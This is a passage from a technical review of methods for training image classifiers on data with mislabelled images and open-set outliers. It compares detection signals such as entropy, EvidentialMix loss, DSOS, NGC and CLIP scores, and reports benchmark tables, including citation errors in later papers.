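Most methods look at how confident the network's prediction is and whether it agrees with the label. Entropy measures the lack of confidence:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the known classes.

A uniform prediction over ten classes has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has an entropy of 0.50 nats, whether or not the favoured class matches the label. Entropy can therefore identify images with uncertain predictions, but it can't distinguish a mislabelled cat from a correctly labelled one.

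Cross-entropy depends on the label. It is 0.09 when a confident prediction matches the label, 2.30 when the prediction is uniform and 4.61 when a confident prediction contradicts the label. Outliers with uniform predictions should therefore fall between clean and mislabelled images, but in practice the groups overlap. *EvidentialMix* plotted the losses from DivideMix, which splits images into clean and noisy by their cross-entropy, and found outliers and mislabelled images almost indistinguishable.

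### Splitting the losses into three groups

EvidentialMix keeps the idea of a middle group but uses a different loss, the subjective logic loss. The network produces an amount of evidence for each class, which is its score for the class or zero if the score is negative. Let α(c) be 1 plus the evidence for class c, and let S be the sum of all the α values. The probability of class c is then α(c)/S, and the loss is

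Σ [ (t(c) − α(c)/S)² + α(c) · (S − α(c)) / (S² · (S + 1)) ],

where t(c) is 1 for the given label and 0 otherwise. The first part is a squared error. The second is a variance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give that class a probability of 91/100. The loss is then about 0.01 if that class is the label and 1.81 if it isn't. With no evidence for any class, every probability is 0.1 and the loss is 0.98. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss stays bounded however low a probability the network gives the label.

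The method trains two networks with different jobs:

1. Both networks train on all the labels as given, for 10 epochs in the case of the classifier and 30 in the case of the sorter.
2. The sorter computes its loss on every training image, and the method fits a mixture of 20 Gaussian curves to these losses. Curves centred at 0.3 or below count as clean, those at 0.7 or above as mislabelled and those in between as outliers. (These limits presumably apply to losses rescaled to between 0 and 1, which would turn the three values above into 0, 1 and 0.54.)
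3. The classifier trains on the clean and mislabelled groups. It ignores the labels of the mislabelled group and uses its own predictions instead. It skips the suspected outliers for that epoch.
4. The sorter trains on the whole set again, with the classifier's predictions replacing labels that are probably wrong. Then the method returns to step 2.

When 30% of the CIFAR-10 training set was noise, all of it outliers from CIFAR-100, EvidentialMix peaked at 92.9% accuracy and DivideMix at 89.3%. When the noise was all mislabelled images, they peaked at 95.3% and 94.3%. EvidentialMix's larger gain with outliers is consistent with better sorting, although its advantage didn't hold for every outlier source and noise rate.

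### Averaging the label with the prediction

Albert and colleagues argue that the middle of the loss range is a poor place to look for outliers, because correctly labelled images that the network finds difficult end up there too. Their method, DSOS, averages the given label with the network's prediction, class by class, and computes the collision entropy of the result:

score = −log Σ m(c)², where m(c) = (t(c) + p(c)) / 2.

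If the network confidently predicts the given label, nearly all of the average falls on one class and the score is close to 0. If it confidently predicts a different class, the average is split evenly between two classes and the score is log 2, or 0.69. If the prediction is uniform over ten classes, the label gets 0.55 and every other class 0.05, for a score of 1.12. Outliers therefore move from the middle to the top of the scale.

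The boundary between clean and noisy images is log 2, or about 0.69. Difficult images can still pass as clean. With ten classes, the network only has to give the image's label a probability just above 0.4 and spread the rest evenly. Hesitant predictions cause more trouble for mislabelled images. If the network gives a mislabelled cat a probability of only 0.6 for "cat" and spreads the rest evenly, the image scores 1.00, which is closer to the outlier's 1.12 than to 0.69.

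The table applies these signals to four made-up images with ten known classes:

| Image | Prediction | Entropy | Cross-entropy | EvidentialMix loss | DSOS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 0.91 for its label | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mislabelled | 0.91 for another class | 0.50 | 4.61 | 1.81 | 0.77 |
| Outlier that puzzles the network | 0.1 for every class | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
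| Outlier that resembles its label | 0.91 for its label | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The first and last rows are identical in every column, so no function of the prediction and the label can distinguish those two images.

Albert and colleagues measured how well the signals work on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the images replaced by ImageNet32 outliers and another 20% mislabelled at random. Each column gives the AUC for separating one group from the other two:

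| Signal | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| EvidentialMix loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DSOS with ordinary entropy | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| DSOS with collision entropy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

DSOS detects outliers much better than EvidentialMix's loss does, but it detects mislabelled images somewhat worse. Albert and colleagues accept this because they expect most noise in web data to be outliers. Few other papers in this area report detection scores for the training set, so most readers have to judge how well a method separates outliers from mislabelled images by its final accuracy.

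Above the boundary, DSOS fits two curves to the scores, one for each kind of noise. It relabels images in the lower group with the network's prediction. For the rest, it applies a softmax to v · y / 0.05, where y is the label and v runs from 0 for an image that is certainly an outlier to 1 for one that certainly belongs to a known class. The target therefore softens gradually as v falls. With ten classes, v = 1 leaves the label almost unchanged, v = 0.1 gives the labelled class a probability of 0.45, and v = 0 gives every class 0.1.

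An ablation on the same CIFAR-100 set tested relabelling and softening separately. Accuracy peaked at 67.56% with neither, 68.09% with relabelling alone, 69.37% with softening alone and 70.54% with both. The combined gain of 3.0 points was slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. At a total noise rate of 80%, however, the fitted curves could not be used to identify the mislabelled group, and Albert and colleagues had to use a fixed limit instead.

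### Neighbours in a graph

The network's features contain information that its final prediction throws away. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *NGC*, use it by building a graph in which each training image is a point, with lines to the images whose features are most similar. For CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels, they connect each image to its 30 nearest neighbours. The method then cleans the graph in each round of training:

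1. Every image passes label information to its neighbours. A cat labelled "dog" in the middle of correctly labelled cats gets the new label "cat".
2. The method removes images with unconvincing labels. An image stays if its given label has a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of known classes, or if the network is very confident about some other class.
3. For each class, it keeps only the largest connected group of images with that label and trains the classifier on those.

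The last step is meant to remove outliers. Suppose a few hundred images of house numbers form their own cluster and all end up with the label "ship". The real ships outnumber them, so the method drops the house numbers, however confident the network is about them.

A single line between two groups is enough to join them, though, so one house number that resembles a ship could bring in the whole cluster of house numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore remove low-confidence images before looking for the largest group. The test in step 2 is lenient for CIFAR-10, where 1/K is 0.1. A house number with nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes is at the limit, so small fluctuations determine whether it stays.

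NGC relabels the images it can correct using their neighbours and discards the rest, which may include mislabelled images as well as outliers, so it doesn't strictly separate the two. On CIFAR-10 with 50% random wrong labels and 10,000 CIFAR-100 outliers, it reached 93.69% accuracy, against 92.73% for DivideMix. With 20,000 outliers the scores were 92.31% and 92.26%, so the graph made almost no difference to accuracy, even though DivideMix has no means of recognising outliers. At test time, NGC can also reject images whose features are far from the average features of every known class.

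### An extra row in the transition matrix

*Extended T* (2020) adds a row for outliers to the transition matrix. To see how such a row could help with sorting, suppose that 64% of cats keep their label, 4% go to each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, and outliers receive every label with probability 0.1. A classifier with an eleventh output for "outlier" looks at an image and considers it equally likely to be a cat or an outlier. If the image's label is "dog", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is an outlier as

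0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.71.

If the label is "cat", the same calculation with 0.64 in place of 0.04 gives about 0.14. Taking the label into account therefore replaces even odds with fairly strong evidence in one direction or the other.

These numbers are hard to estimate because no training image is labelled "outlier". A method has to infer both the extra output and the extra row. Wolves and buses also share a single row, so the matrix can't record differences in how they are labelled, which is the information needed for hard noise.

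### What entropy can and cannot detect

Feng and colleagues examined the limits of entropy formally. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the network has fitted the label probabilities but hasn't memorised individual labels, which is roughly its state after a short warm-up. Write q for an image's clean probabilities among the A known classes, and O for its open-set share. The network's prediction is then

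- q for a clean image,
- (1 − O) · q + O/A for easy noise, where outliers get random labels,
- (1 − O) · q plus the whole of each outlier class's probability on its matching known class, for hard noise.

By the theorem, the entropy under easy noise is at least as high as for the clean image, because mixing any probability distribution with a uniform one never lowers its entropy. Hard noise can raise or lower the entropy.

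Consider again an image with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for three known classes and 0.5 for an unknown one:

| Case | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Easy noise | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 | 1.06 |
| Hard noise, labelled as class 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Hard noise, labelled as class 2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.90 |

Here both versions of hard noise look cleaner than the clean image. The order reverses for an image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for two known classes and 0.3 for an unknown class labelled as class 2. Hard noise then has an entropy of 0.67, and the clean image has an entropy of 0.41.

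The theorem compares versions of the same image, but a detector has to compare different images. A blurred but correctly labelled photograph can easily have a higher entropy than a picture that is only partly an outlier. The gap in entropy is much wider for typical outliers. If an image certainly belongs to no known class, the fitted prediction under easy noise is uniform, with an entropy of 2.30 for ten classes. Under hard noise, the prediction puts all the probability on one class, so the entropy is 0, the same as for an unambiguous clean image.

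Feng and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-O after 20 epochs of warm-up, including at a noise rate of 40%. Entropy separated easy outliers from clean images far better than it separated hard ones. They then tried two pretrained networks in place of the randomly initialised one. One was trained with MoCo, which learns to match different views of the same unlabelled image, and the other was the image encoder from CLIP, which is trained to match images with texts. Neither significantly improved the detection of hard outliers.

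A pretrained network's features should separate tigers from leopards, but the classifier on top of the network still learns from the labels. If good features group all the tigers together, and all the tigers are labelled "leopard", the classifier can learn this rule quickly and apply it with confidence, so better features make the wrong labels more predictable.

### Comparing the image with the names of classes

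CLIP can also judge a label directly, without training on the noisy dataset at all. Feng and colleagues' score works like this:

1. Turn the label into a short text, such as "A photo of class leopard", and convert it to features with CLIP's text half.
2. Do the same for a list of other classes.
3. Convert the image to features with CLIP's image half and measure its similarity to every text.
4. Subtract the highest similarity among the other classes from the similarity to the label.

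Suppose a picture of a tiger is labelled "leopard", and its similarity is 0.27 to "leopard" and 0.31 to "tiger". Its score is the difference, −0.04, and a low score suggests noise. The similarity comes from CLIP's earlier training, so the wrong labels in the new dataset can't corrupt it. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this score consistently did better than entropy and worked for both easy and hard noise. They present the comparison as histograms, in which the groups still overlap, and don't give a detection rate.

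The test may be too easy for CLIP. The outliers in ImageNet-O belong to ordinary ImageNet classes, and CLIP's huge training set of captioned images probably included most of those classes by name. Feng and colleagues suggest using either a selected list of likely true classes or all the categories of a large dataset such as ImageNet. The full ImageNet list contains the true class of every outlier in ImageNet-O, so detecting an outlier with that list amounts to naming an everyday object, which CLIP does well.

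The list of names has no entry for a zoo map, so a zoo map labelled "jasmine" could still get a low score if another name happens to fit better, but this isn't guaranteed. A long list also raises the risk of false alarms, because CLIP may match a correctly labelled leopard slightly better to "jaguar". A harder test would leave the outliers' true classes off the list, or use specialised images such as microscope slides, which CLIP is less likely to recognise.

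The ImageNet-O test also doesn't show whether the method can tell outliers from mislabelled images, because it included only outliers and clean images. A cat labelled "dog" would get a low score too, if "cat" is on the list. One could check which name matches the image best, since a known class would suggest a mislabelled image and any other class an outlier. That seems a natural extension, but the published comparison doesn't test it.

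### Predictions that change between two views

Recent sorting methods combine several signals. Sun and colleagues assume that a network's predictions are unstable for outliers. Their method, Jo-SNC, makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it differently, and compares the network's predictions for them. The earlier Jo-SRC flagged an image as a possible outlier when the two versions got different top classes. Jo-SNC uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no class in common, so it also counts smaller changes in the predictions, even if the top class stays the same.

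The method first counts an image as clean if its prediction is close to its label, or if its ten nearest neighbours all share that label and are clean enough on average. Of the remaining images, it treats those with a large divergence between views as outliers and the others as mislabelled. The thresholds are running averages for each class, so nobody has to set them by hand. But some images will nearly always lie above an average, so the method is likely to find "outliers" even in a class that has none.

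Jo-SNC limits the damage from mistaking a mislabelled image for an outlier. For each suspected outlier, it finds the class to which a slowly updated copy of the network gives the lowest probability, then trains the network to lower its own probability for that class. If the class is "frog", this is correct for a house number and very probably correct for a mislabelled cat, so treating the cat as an outlier does little damage. For mislabelled images, Jo-SNC uses soft targets that favour the copy's five most likely classes, in case the top one is wrong.

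A prediction can be stable across views without being confident, which is a weakness of this signal. If the network assigns every class the same probability in both views of a house number, which is the best available answer, the divergence is 0 and the method counts the image as mislabelled. Measuring the entropy of the prediction would have identified it as an outlier. A tiger labelled "leopard" passes as clean if the network predicts "leopard" in both views.

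### Margins between classes

*Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so an image can get a "no" for every class. It also learns a prototype, or typical feature vector, for each class in a second space, where it uses neighbours to select clean images.

To find outliers, the method computes a negative margin, which is the gap between the probability of "no" for the given label and the highest probability of "no" among the other classes. A correctly labelled airplane might have 0.05 for "not an airplane" and 0.99 for "not a frog", a gap of 0.94. A house number labelled as an airplane might have 0.97 and 0.99, and the small gap of 0.02 marks it as an outlier.

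However, the margin as defined has trouble with mislabelled images that the network recognises. For example, a cat labelled "dog" might score 0.97 for "not a dog", 0.05 for "not a cat" and 0.99 for "not a frog". The formula compares the label's "no" score with the highest "no" score among the other classes. It therefore ignores the low score for "not a cat", and the gap is again 0.02. Using the lowest "no" score among the other classes instead would reveal the difference.

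The method's best setting is consistent with imprecise detection of outliers. The method performed best on CIFAR80N-O when it filtered out the 10% of images with the smallest margins, at most 5,000 images, although the set contains 10,000 outliers. Filtering out more images lowered performance because it removed useful images of the known classes.

Zhao and colleagues also use margins to divide noisy images into mislabelled ones, which they relabel, and outliers, which they discard. Their main concern is the earlier step of selecting clean images. Small-loss selection tends to pick too few, and any correctly labelled image it misses may then be relabelled or discarded. They therefore also add images to the clean set when the network predicts their given label with high confidence. They report better results than many earlier methods on CIFAR80N-O and several web datasets.

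A related weakness is that sorting methods often need thresholds tuned to each dataset. *PNP* (Sun, 2022) addresses this by training a dedicated part of the network to estimate the probability of each noise type directly.

### Descriptions written by a language model

*Content Diversity-guided Ambiguity Mitigation for Open-Set Noisy Label Learning* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2026) adds outside knowledge in the form of text. GPT-4o writes five descriptions of what each class looks like and one of what sets it apart from other classes. CLIP's text encoder turns these descriptions into features, which the method blends into the prototypes. Without them, the prototypes would come only from noisily labelled images. The method also trains the network to focus on the same parts of an image as CLIP.

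Two networks then compare every image with the prototypes. If both match an image to its given label, the method treats the image as clean. For each of the others, it subtracts the second-highest similarity from the highest. An outlier should be about equally far from every prototype, so the method discards images with a small difference as outliers. It treats the rest as mislabelled and gives them new labels.

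This rule has trouble with similar classes. The method may delete a mislabelled cat that could pass for a dog, because the image matches both classes almost equally well. It may also relabel a wolf from "ship" to "dog" if the image matches "dog" far better than any other class, though this error may do little harm.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% random wrong labels and 20,000 CIFAR-100 outliers, the method reached 95.25% accuracy, about 3 points above NGC and DivideMix. With 10,000 outliers, it reached 95.82%. In that setting, Zhou and colleagues also replaced the detailed descriptions with class names alone, which lowered accuracy by only about half a point, to 95.28%. Irrelevant text gave 93.86%, still above DivideMix's 92.73%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from CLIP and the class names. The concern about CLIP's training data applies here too, because CLIP very probably learned about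 cats, trucks and wolves from mostly correct captions, an advantage the older methods didn't have.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR80N-O, with the settings again named after the closed-set noise alone:

| Method | Network | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 7 layers | 29.37 | 4.20 | 22.25 |
| Co-teaching | 7 layers | 60.38 | 16.59 | 42.42 |
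| Sun and colleagues | 7 layers | 67.81 | 41.10 | 62.57 |
| Dual representation spaces | 7 layers | 69.61 | 49.30 | 67.27 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 layers | 72.88 | 44.28 | – |

Zhou and colleagues use a larger network, so the first column, where they lead, isn't a fair comparison. Their table also appears to swap the CIFAR80N-O scores of three older methods, including Jo-SRC, with scores from a version of the dataset without outliers. Sun and colleagues list Jo-SRC at 65.83% in the first setting, while Zhou and colleagues list it at 58.15%.

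### Is sorting necessary for high accuracy?

A method can also try to make outliers harmless without identifying them. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* partly does this with CECL, a two-step contrastive method. CECL builds on class expansion, so failing to recognise the outliers that join a known class matters less.

SSR is another example. It has no outlier detector and limits the damage by holding back from relabelling. Feng and colleagues compared it with three other methods on CIFAR100-O, where outliers are the only noise. The plain-training scores come from their experiments with cross-entropy on the same dataset:

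| Method | 20% easy (%) | 40% easy (%) | 20% hard (%) | 40% hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.4 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 82.9 |
| DivideMix | 78.3 | 75.4 | 73.8 | 67.5 |
| DSOS | 84.6 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| EvidentialMix | 88.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| SSR | 88.9 | 87.5 | 89.5 | 87.1 |

SSR matched EvidentialMix on hard noise and beat it by almost 5 points at 40% easy noise, where sorting should be easiest. DSOS was well behind both, although its score detected random outliers best in Albert and colleagues' test. Feng and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned settings may explain part of this. Each method also has several components that affect accuracy independently of sorting.

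Treating outliers as mislabelled images can still reduce accuracy. At 40% hard noise, DivideMix scored 15 points below plain training. EvidentialMix, which trains its classifier in much the same way but skips suspected outliers, scored almost 20 points above DivideMix. It is unclear why skipping them helped so much on hard noise, since an outlier that the network confidently matches to its label gets the same low loss as a clean image. Perhaps many of the hard outliers in CIFAR100-O don't resemble their assigned class closely enough for the network to match them to it early in training. Counting how many outliers EvidentialMix skipped would show whether this is the case.

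## Does the outlier source change which robust method works best?

The outlier source sometimes changes which robust method works best, though the gap between methods is then usually only a point or two. In a few direct comparisons, one method came first with CIFAR-100 outliers and another with ImageNet32. More often, the same method won with every source, and the source affected only how much it gained over plain training. The choice of known classes and the way outliers get their labels have changed the rankings more than the source has.

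### One winner with six sources

Wang and colleagues ran the widest comparison of sources. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost relative to plain training on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise:

| Outlier source | Backward | Forward | Bootstrapping | CNN-CRF | Iterative learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −7.0 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +1.7 | +16.4 |
| ImageNet32 | −6.3 | +8.1 | −0.8 | +8.9 | +20.8 |
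| SVHN | −4.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +21.3 |
| Gaussian noise | −7.0 | +10.7 | −2.9 | +10.6 | +18.4 |
| Corruption | −7.2 | +6.4 | −1.4 | +6.9 | +17.1 |
| Low resolution | −7.4 | +5.7 | +2.0 | +6.7 | +20.4 |

Iterative learning, which gives suspected outliers less weight, scored highest with all six outlier sources, and Backward correction scored lowest with all of them. CNN-CRF came second with every source except Gaussian noise, where Forward beat it by 0.2 points. Iterative learning also reduced the differences in score between outliers taken from other datasets. Plain training scored 6.5 points higher with CIFAR-100 outliers than with SVHN outliers, but iterative learning's scores with CIFAR-100, ImageNet32 and SVHN were within 1.7 points of each other.

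The size of each method's gain varies much more with the outlier source than the methods' ranking does. Forward correction gains 8.1 points with ImageNet32 but only 0.3 with SVHN, so testing it on ImageNet32 alone would greatly overstate its benefit with SVHN. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on images taken from other datasets to those images' resemblance to CIFAR-10. At first sight, this can't explain why forward correction gained most on Gaussian noise.

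Surviving traces of the original pictures don't explain the order either. All the damaged images started out as CIFAR-10 images, so a network might still recognise some of them. A recognisable truck labelled "airplane" is ordinary closed-set noise, which Forward handles well. If Wang and colleagues added the noise to the pictures and didn't clip the result, averaging over 8×8 pixel blocks would shrink the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.125, compared with roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10's pixel values. A network could then still find the coarse layout of light and dark. But the low-resolution images keep the same layout without any noise, and Forward gained only 5.7 points on them.

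Lee and Chung did not find Forward's gain on ImageNet32. Their class filter would remove the images that Forward can help with, but Forward also helped little on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in their experiments, so the filter may not explain the missing gain.

### When D2L and LTEC trade places

The same study shows the clearest change in ranking, between LTEC, which trains only on images with a consistently low loss, and D2L, which mixes the given labels with the network's predictions. At a 40% noise rate, LTEC led D2L by 86.37% to 85.32% with CIFAR-100 outliers, but D2L led LTEC by 87.91% to 86.63% with ImageNet32 outliers.

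Both gaps are over a point, and Lee and Chung's runs on clean CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so the reversal is probably real.

It may have less to do with the source as such than with how much harm the outliers do. The table lists all six of Lee and Chung's open-set settings in order of the accuracy that plain training lost:

| Known classes | Outliers | Lost by plain training | Gained by D2L | Gained by LTEC |
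|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32, 20% | 2.32 | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20% | 3.85 | 2.68 | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32, 40% | 4.69 | 2.01 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, 20% | 5.30 | 3.81 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 40% | 7.95 | 2.68 | 3.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN, 40% | 11.06 | 2.98 | 3.63 |

D2L scores highest in the four settings where plain training lost the least accuracy, and LTEC scores highest in the two where plain training lost the most. Six settings are not many, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, LTEC's scores with the two outlier sources differ by only 0.3 points, although plain training scored 3.3 points higher with ImageNet32 than with the other source. This would be expected if LTEC discarded nearly all the outliers from either source, leaving the same number of clean images. LTEC also discards some clean images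 that are hard to learn, which lowers accuracy by about the same amount whatever the outliers are. When the outliers do little harm, this loss cancels most of the benefit of removing them.

D2L keeps every image, so it avoids this problem. Part of its gain also seems unrelated to outliers. With 20% ImageNet32 outliers, it reached 90.60% accuracy, about the same as plain training on all of clean CIFAR-10 (90.59%), even though a fifth of the clean images were missing. A method's gain over plain training therefore doesn't measure only how well it handles outliers.

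RoG, the classifier that Lee and colleagues fit to a trained network's features, shows a similar pattern at 60% noise, gaining most where plain training had lost most. It gained 4.4 points with CIFAR-100 outliers, 2.8 with a mixture of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 0.2 with ImageNet alone. A classifier fitted after training cannot make up for the missing clean images, so RoG had less lost accuracy to recover with ImageNet.

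### RoG's scores in later papers

RoG's results can appear under the wrong outlier source in later papers. Lee and colleagues list their open-set scores in the order CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a mixture of the two. In *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested their own method on the same training sets but put the mixture in the middle column. They copied Lee and colleagues' scores without reordering them, so RoG's ImageNet and mixture scores are swapped.

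A second slip followed. Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*, start with ImageNet, then CIFAR-100, then both. RoG's three numbers again appear in their old order. As a result, the three papers disagree about what RoG scored:

| Paper | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 83.37 | 87.05 | 84.35 |
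| Zhang and colleagues | 83.4 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues | 87.1 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

The first row is the original and the one to use. Hoang and colleagues' version swaps a different pair of columns from the earlier mistake, so it is not a straight copy of it. Their numbers probably still come from Zhang and colleagues, directly or through another paper. The evidence is the row for L2R, a method Lee and colleagues never tested. Zhang and colleagues give L2R 81.8% with CIFAR-100, 81.3% with both and 85.0% with ImageNet. Hoang and colleagues print 81.8, 81.8 and 85.0 from left to right, which is the same sequence with one digit changed, but their columns are in a different order.

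Most of Zhang and colleagues' table can still be used to compare outlier sources. The errors affect only the two rows taken from Lee and colleagues, RoG and plain training with a DenseNet, and the CIFAR-100 scores in those rows are correct. In Hoang and colleagues' table, the row for Zhang and colleagues' method matches the original, and the row for Hoang and colleagues' own method shows no sign of a mistake. The RoG and L2R rows are not safe to use.

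The column mix-up in Zhang and colleagues' table makes the ranking of RoG and L2R appear to change with the outlier source. In the table, RoG beats L2R with CIFAR-100 outliers but loses to it with ImageNet outliers, 84.4% to 85.0%. With the columns corrected, RoG beats L2R with all three sources.

The corrected scores, all for CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, are:

| Method | Network | CIFAR-100 (%) | Both (%) | ImageNet (%) |
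|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | ResNet-29 | 77.8 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| Plain training | DenseNet-100 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 86.9 |
| Plain training | Wide ResNet | 82.8 | 84.7 | 88.7 |
| L2R | Wide ResNet | 81.8 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| RoG | DenseNet-100 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Distill | ResNet-29 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| Distill | Wide ResNet | 92.3 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| INOLML | Wide ResNet | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

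L2R ("learning to reweight") weights each training image by whether training on it would lower the loss on a small set of trusted images. Zhang and colleagues' Distill also either keeps each image's label or replaces it with the network's prediction. INOLML, from Hoang and colleagues, builds on Distill but selects reference images from the noisy training set instead of relying on people to check them.

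INOLML scored highest with every source. The differences between sources were again smaller for the better methods. With the Wide ResNet, scores were higher with ImageNet than with CIFAR-100 by 5.9 points for plain training, 1.7 for Distill and 0.9 for INOLML. L2R did worse than plain training in all three cases, by 1.0 point with CIFAR-100 and 3.7 with ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reweighting alone may not be enough for this kind of noise.

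Distill has advantages that RoG lacks, including ten trusted images per class and much stronger data augmentation, so its lead doesn't come only from how it treats outliers. INOLML has no trusted images, and up to 40% of the reference images it chose were noisy, yet it still beat Distill. Hoang and colleagues think the outliers among these reference images may have acted as useful regularisation, but they didn't test this separately.

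### DivideMix and EvidentialMix

*EvidentialMix* compares the method of that name, which skips suspected outliers, with DivideMix, which relabels them, and with RoG and iterative learning. The scores below are from the best epoch, with outliers as the only noise:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 30% | ImageNet32, 30% | CIFAR-100, 60% | ImageNet32, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 91.4 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
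| Iterative learning | 90.4 | 91.8 | 83.4 | 87.7 |
| DivideMix | 89.3 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| EvidentialMix | 92.9 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

At 60% noise, the best method depends on the outlier source. EvidentialMix leads by 1.6 points with CIFAR-100 outliers, and DivideMix leads by 1.3 with ImageNet32. At 30% noise, EvidentialMix is best with both sources, but DivideMix ranks second with ImageNet32 and last with CIFAR-100.

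The paper reports no standard deviations, but its results for training sets with only closed-set noise give a rough estimate of chance variation. It lists these scores once under each outlier source. These training sets contained no outliers, so the two lists should differ only by chance. Their best scores differ by at most 0.5 points, which is less than either lead at 60% noise.

DivideMix scored 3.1 to 3.5 points lower with outliers from CIFAR-100 than with outliers from ImageNet32, whereas the gap for EvidentialMix was at most 0.6 points. Some of the ImageNet32 images may not have been outliers, which could explain the difference. The paper describes them as randomly selected and mentions no class filter. If a husky from ImageNet32 is labeled "ship", DivideMix can relabel it "dog" and gain a good training image. CIFAR-100 has wolves instead of huskies, and a wolf relabeled "dog" would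 still be mislabeled. EvidentialMix might exclude the husky along with the real outliers.

This can't be the full explanation. When mislabelled CIFAR-10 images made up a quarter of the noise at the 60% rate, EvidentialMix beat DivideMix with ImageNet32 too, 93.7% to 92.8%, although most of the ImageNet32 images remained. Repeating the experiment without the ImageNet32 classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as huskies, would show how much of DivideMix's lead depends on them.

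Iterative learning also did 4.3 points worse with CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, while Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between these two sources at 40%. *EvidentialMix* used its own reimplementation of the method because the original code wasn't public, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

At 60% noise, RoG was slightly more accurate with CIFAR-100 outliers than with ImageNet32 outliers at its best epoch. But by the last epoch, its accuracy was 3.8 points higher with ImageNet32, close to the 3.7-point gap that Lee and colleagues found.

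### Adding outliers to a set with wrong labels

Wu and colleagues used three sources in a different design. They gave half of the training images random labels, then added 10,000 or 20,000 outliers without removing anything. Besides CIFAR-100, the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet and from Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. These are the accuracies of DivideMix and of NGC, their own graph-based method, averaged over three runs:

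| Known classes | Outliers | DivideMix (%) | NGC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 from CIFAR-100 | 92.73 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 from CIFAR-100 | 92.26 | 92.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 94.08 | 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 93.83 | 93.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 from Places-365 | 93.81 | 94.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 from Places-365 | 93.59 | 93.67 |
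| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 70.38 | 74.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 69.89 | 73.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 from Places-365 | 70.01 | 74.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 from Places-365 | 69.84 | 73.44 |

DivideMix wins only on CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. That would fit the husky explanation, because Tiny ImageNet includes several breeds of dog and cat, but the leads are about 0.3 points, similar to the standard deviations of NGC's scores there (0.2 to 0.4). CIFAR-100 was again the worst outlier source for DivideMix, by 1.1 to 1.6 points.

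Changing the known classes had a far larger effect than changing the outlier source. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, NGC led by 3.6 to 4.9 points with either outlier source. Iterative learning was 11 to 14 points ahead of RoG with every source on CIFAR-10, but slightly behind it with both sources on CIFAR-100.

The source did affect which methods were good at OOD detection. Wu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 outliers and tested whether each method could recognise new images from the same outlier source. NGC was best for every source, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94. For CIFAR-100 outliers, the second-best method was the highest class probability (0.70). For Tiny ImageNet it was the Mahalanobis distance (0.78), and for Places-365 it was SSD, a detector that learns its features without labels (0.77).

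### Rankings that change while the source stays the same

Even with one source, a method that does well on one benchmark can fail on another. Albert and colleagues used only ImageNet32 outliers, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and 20% of the images mislabelled. The table gives the accuracy at the best epoch:

| Method | 20% outliers | 40% outliers | 60% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.68 | 58.94 | 46.02 |
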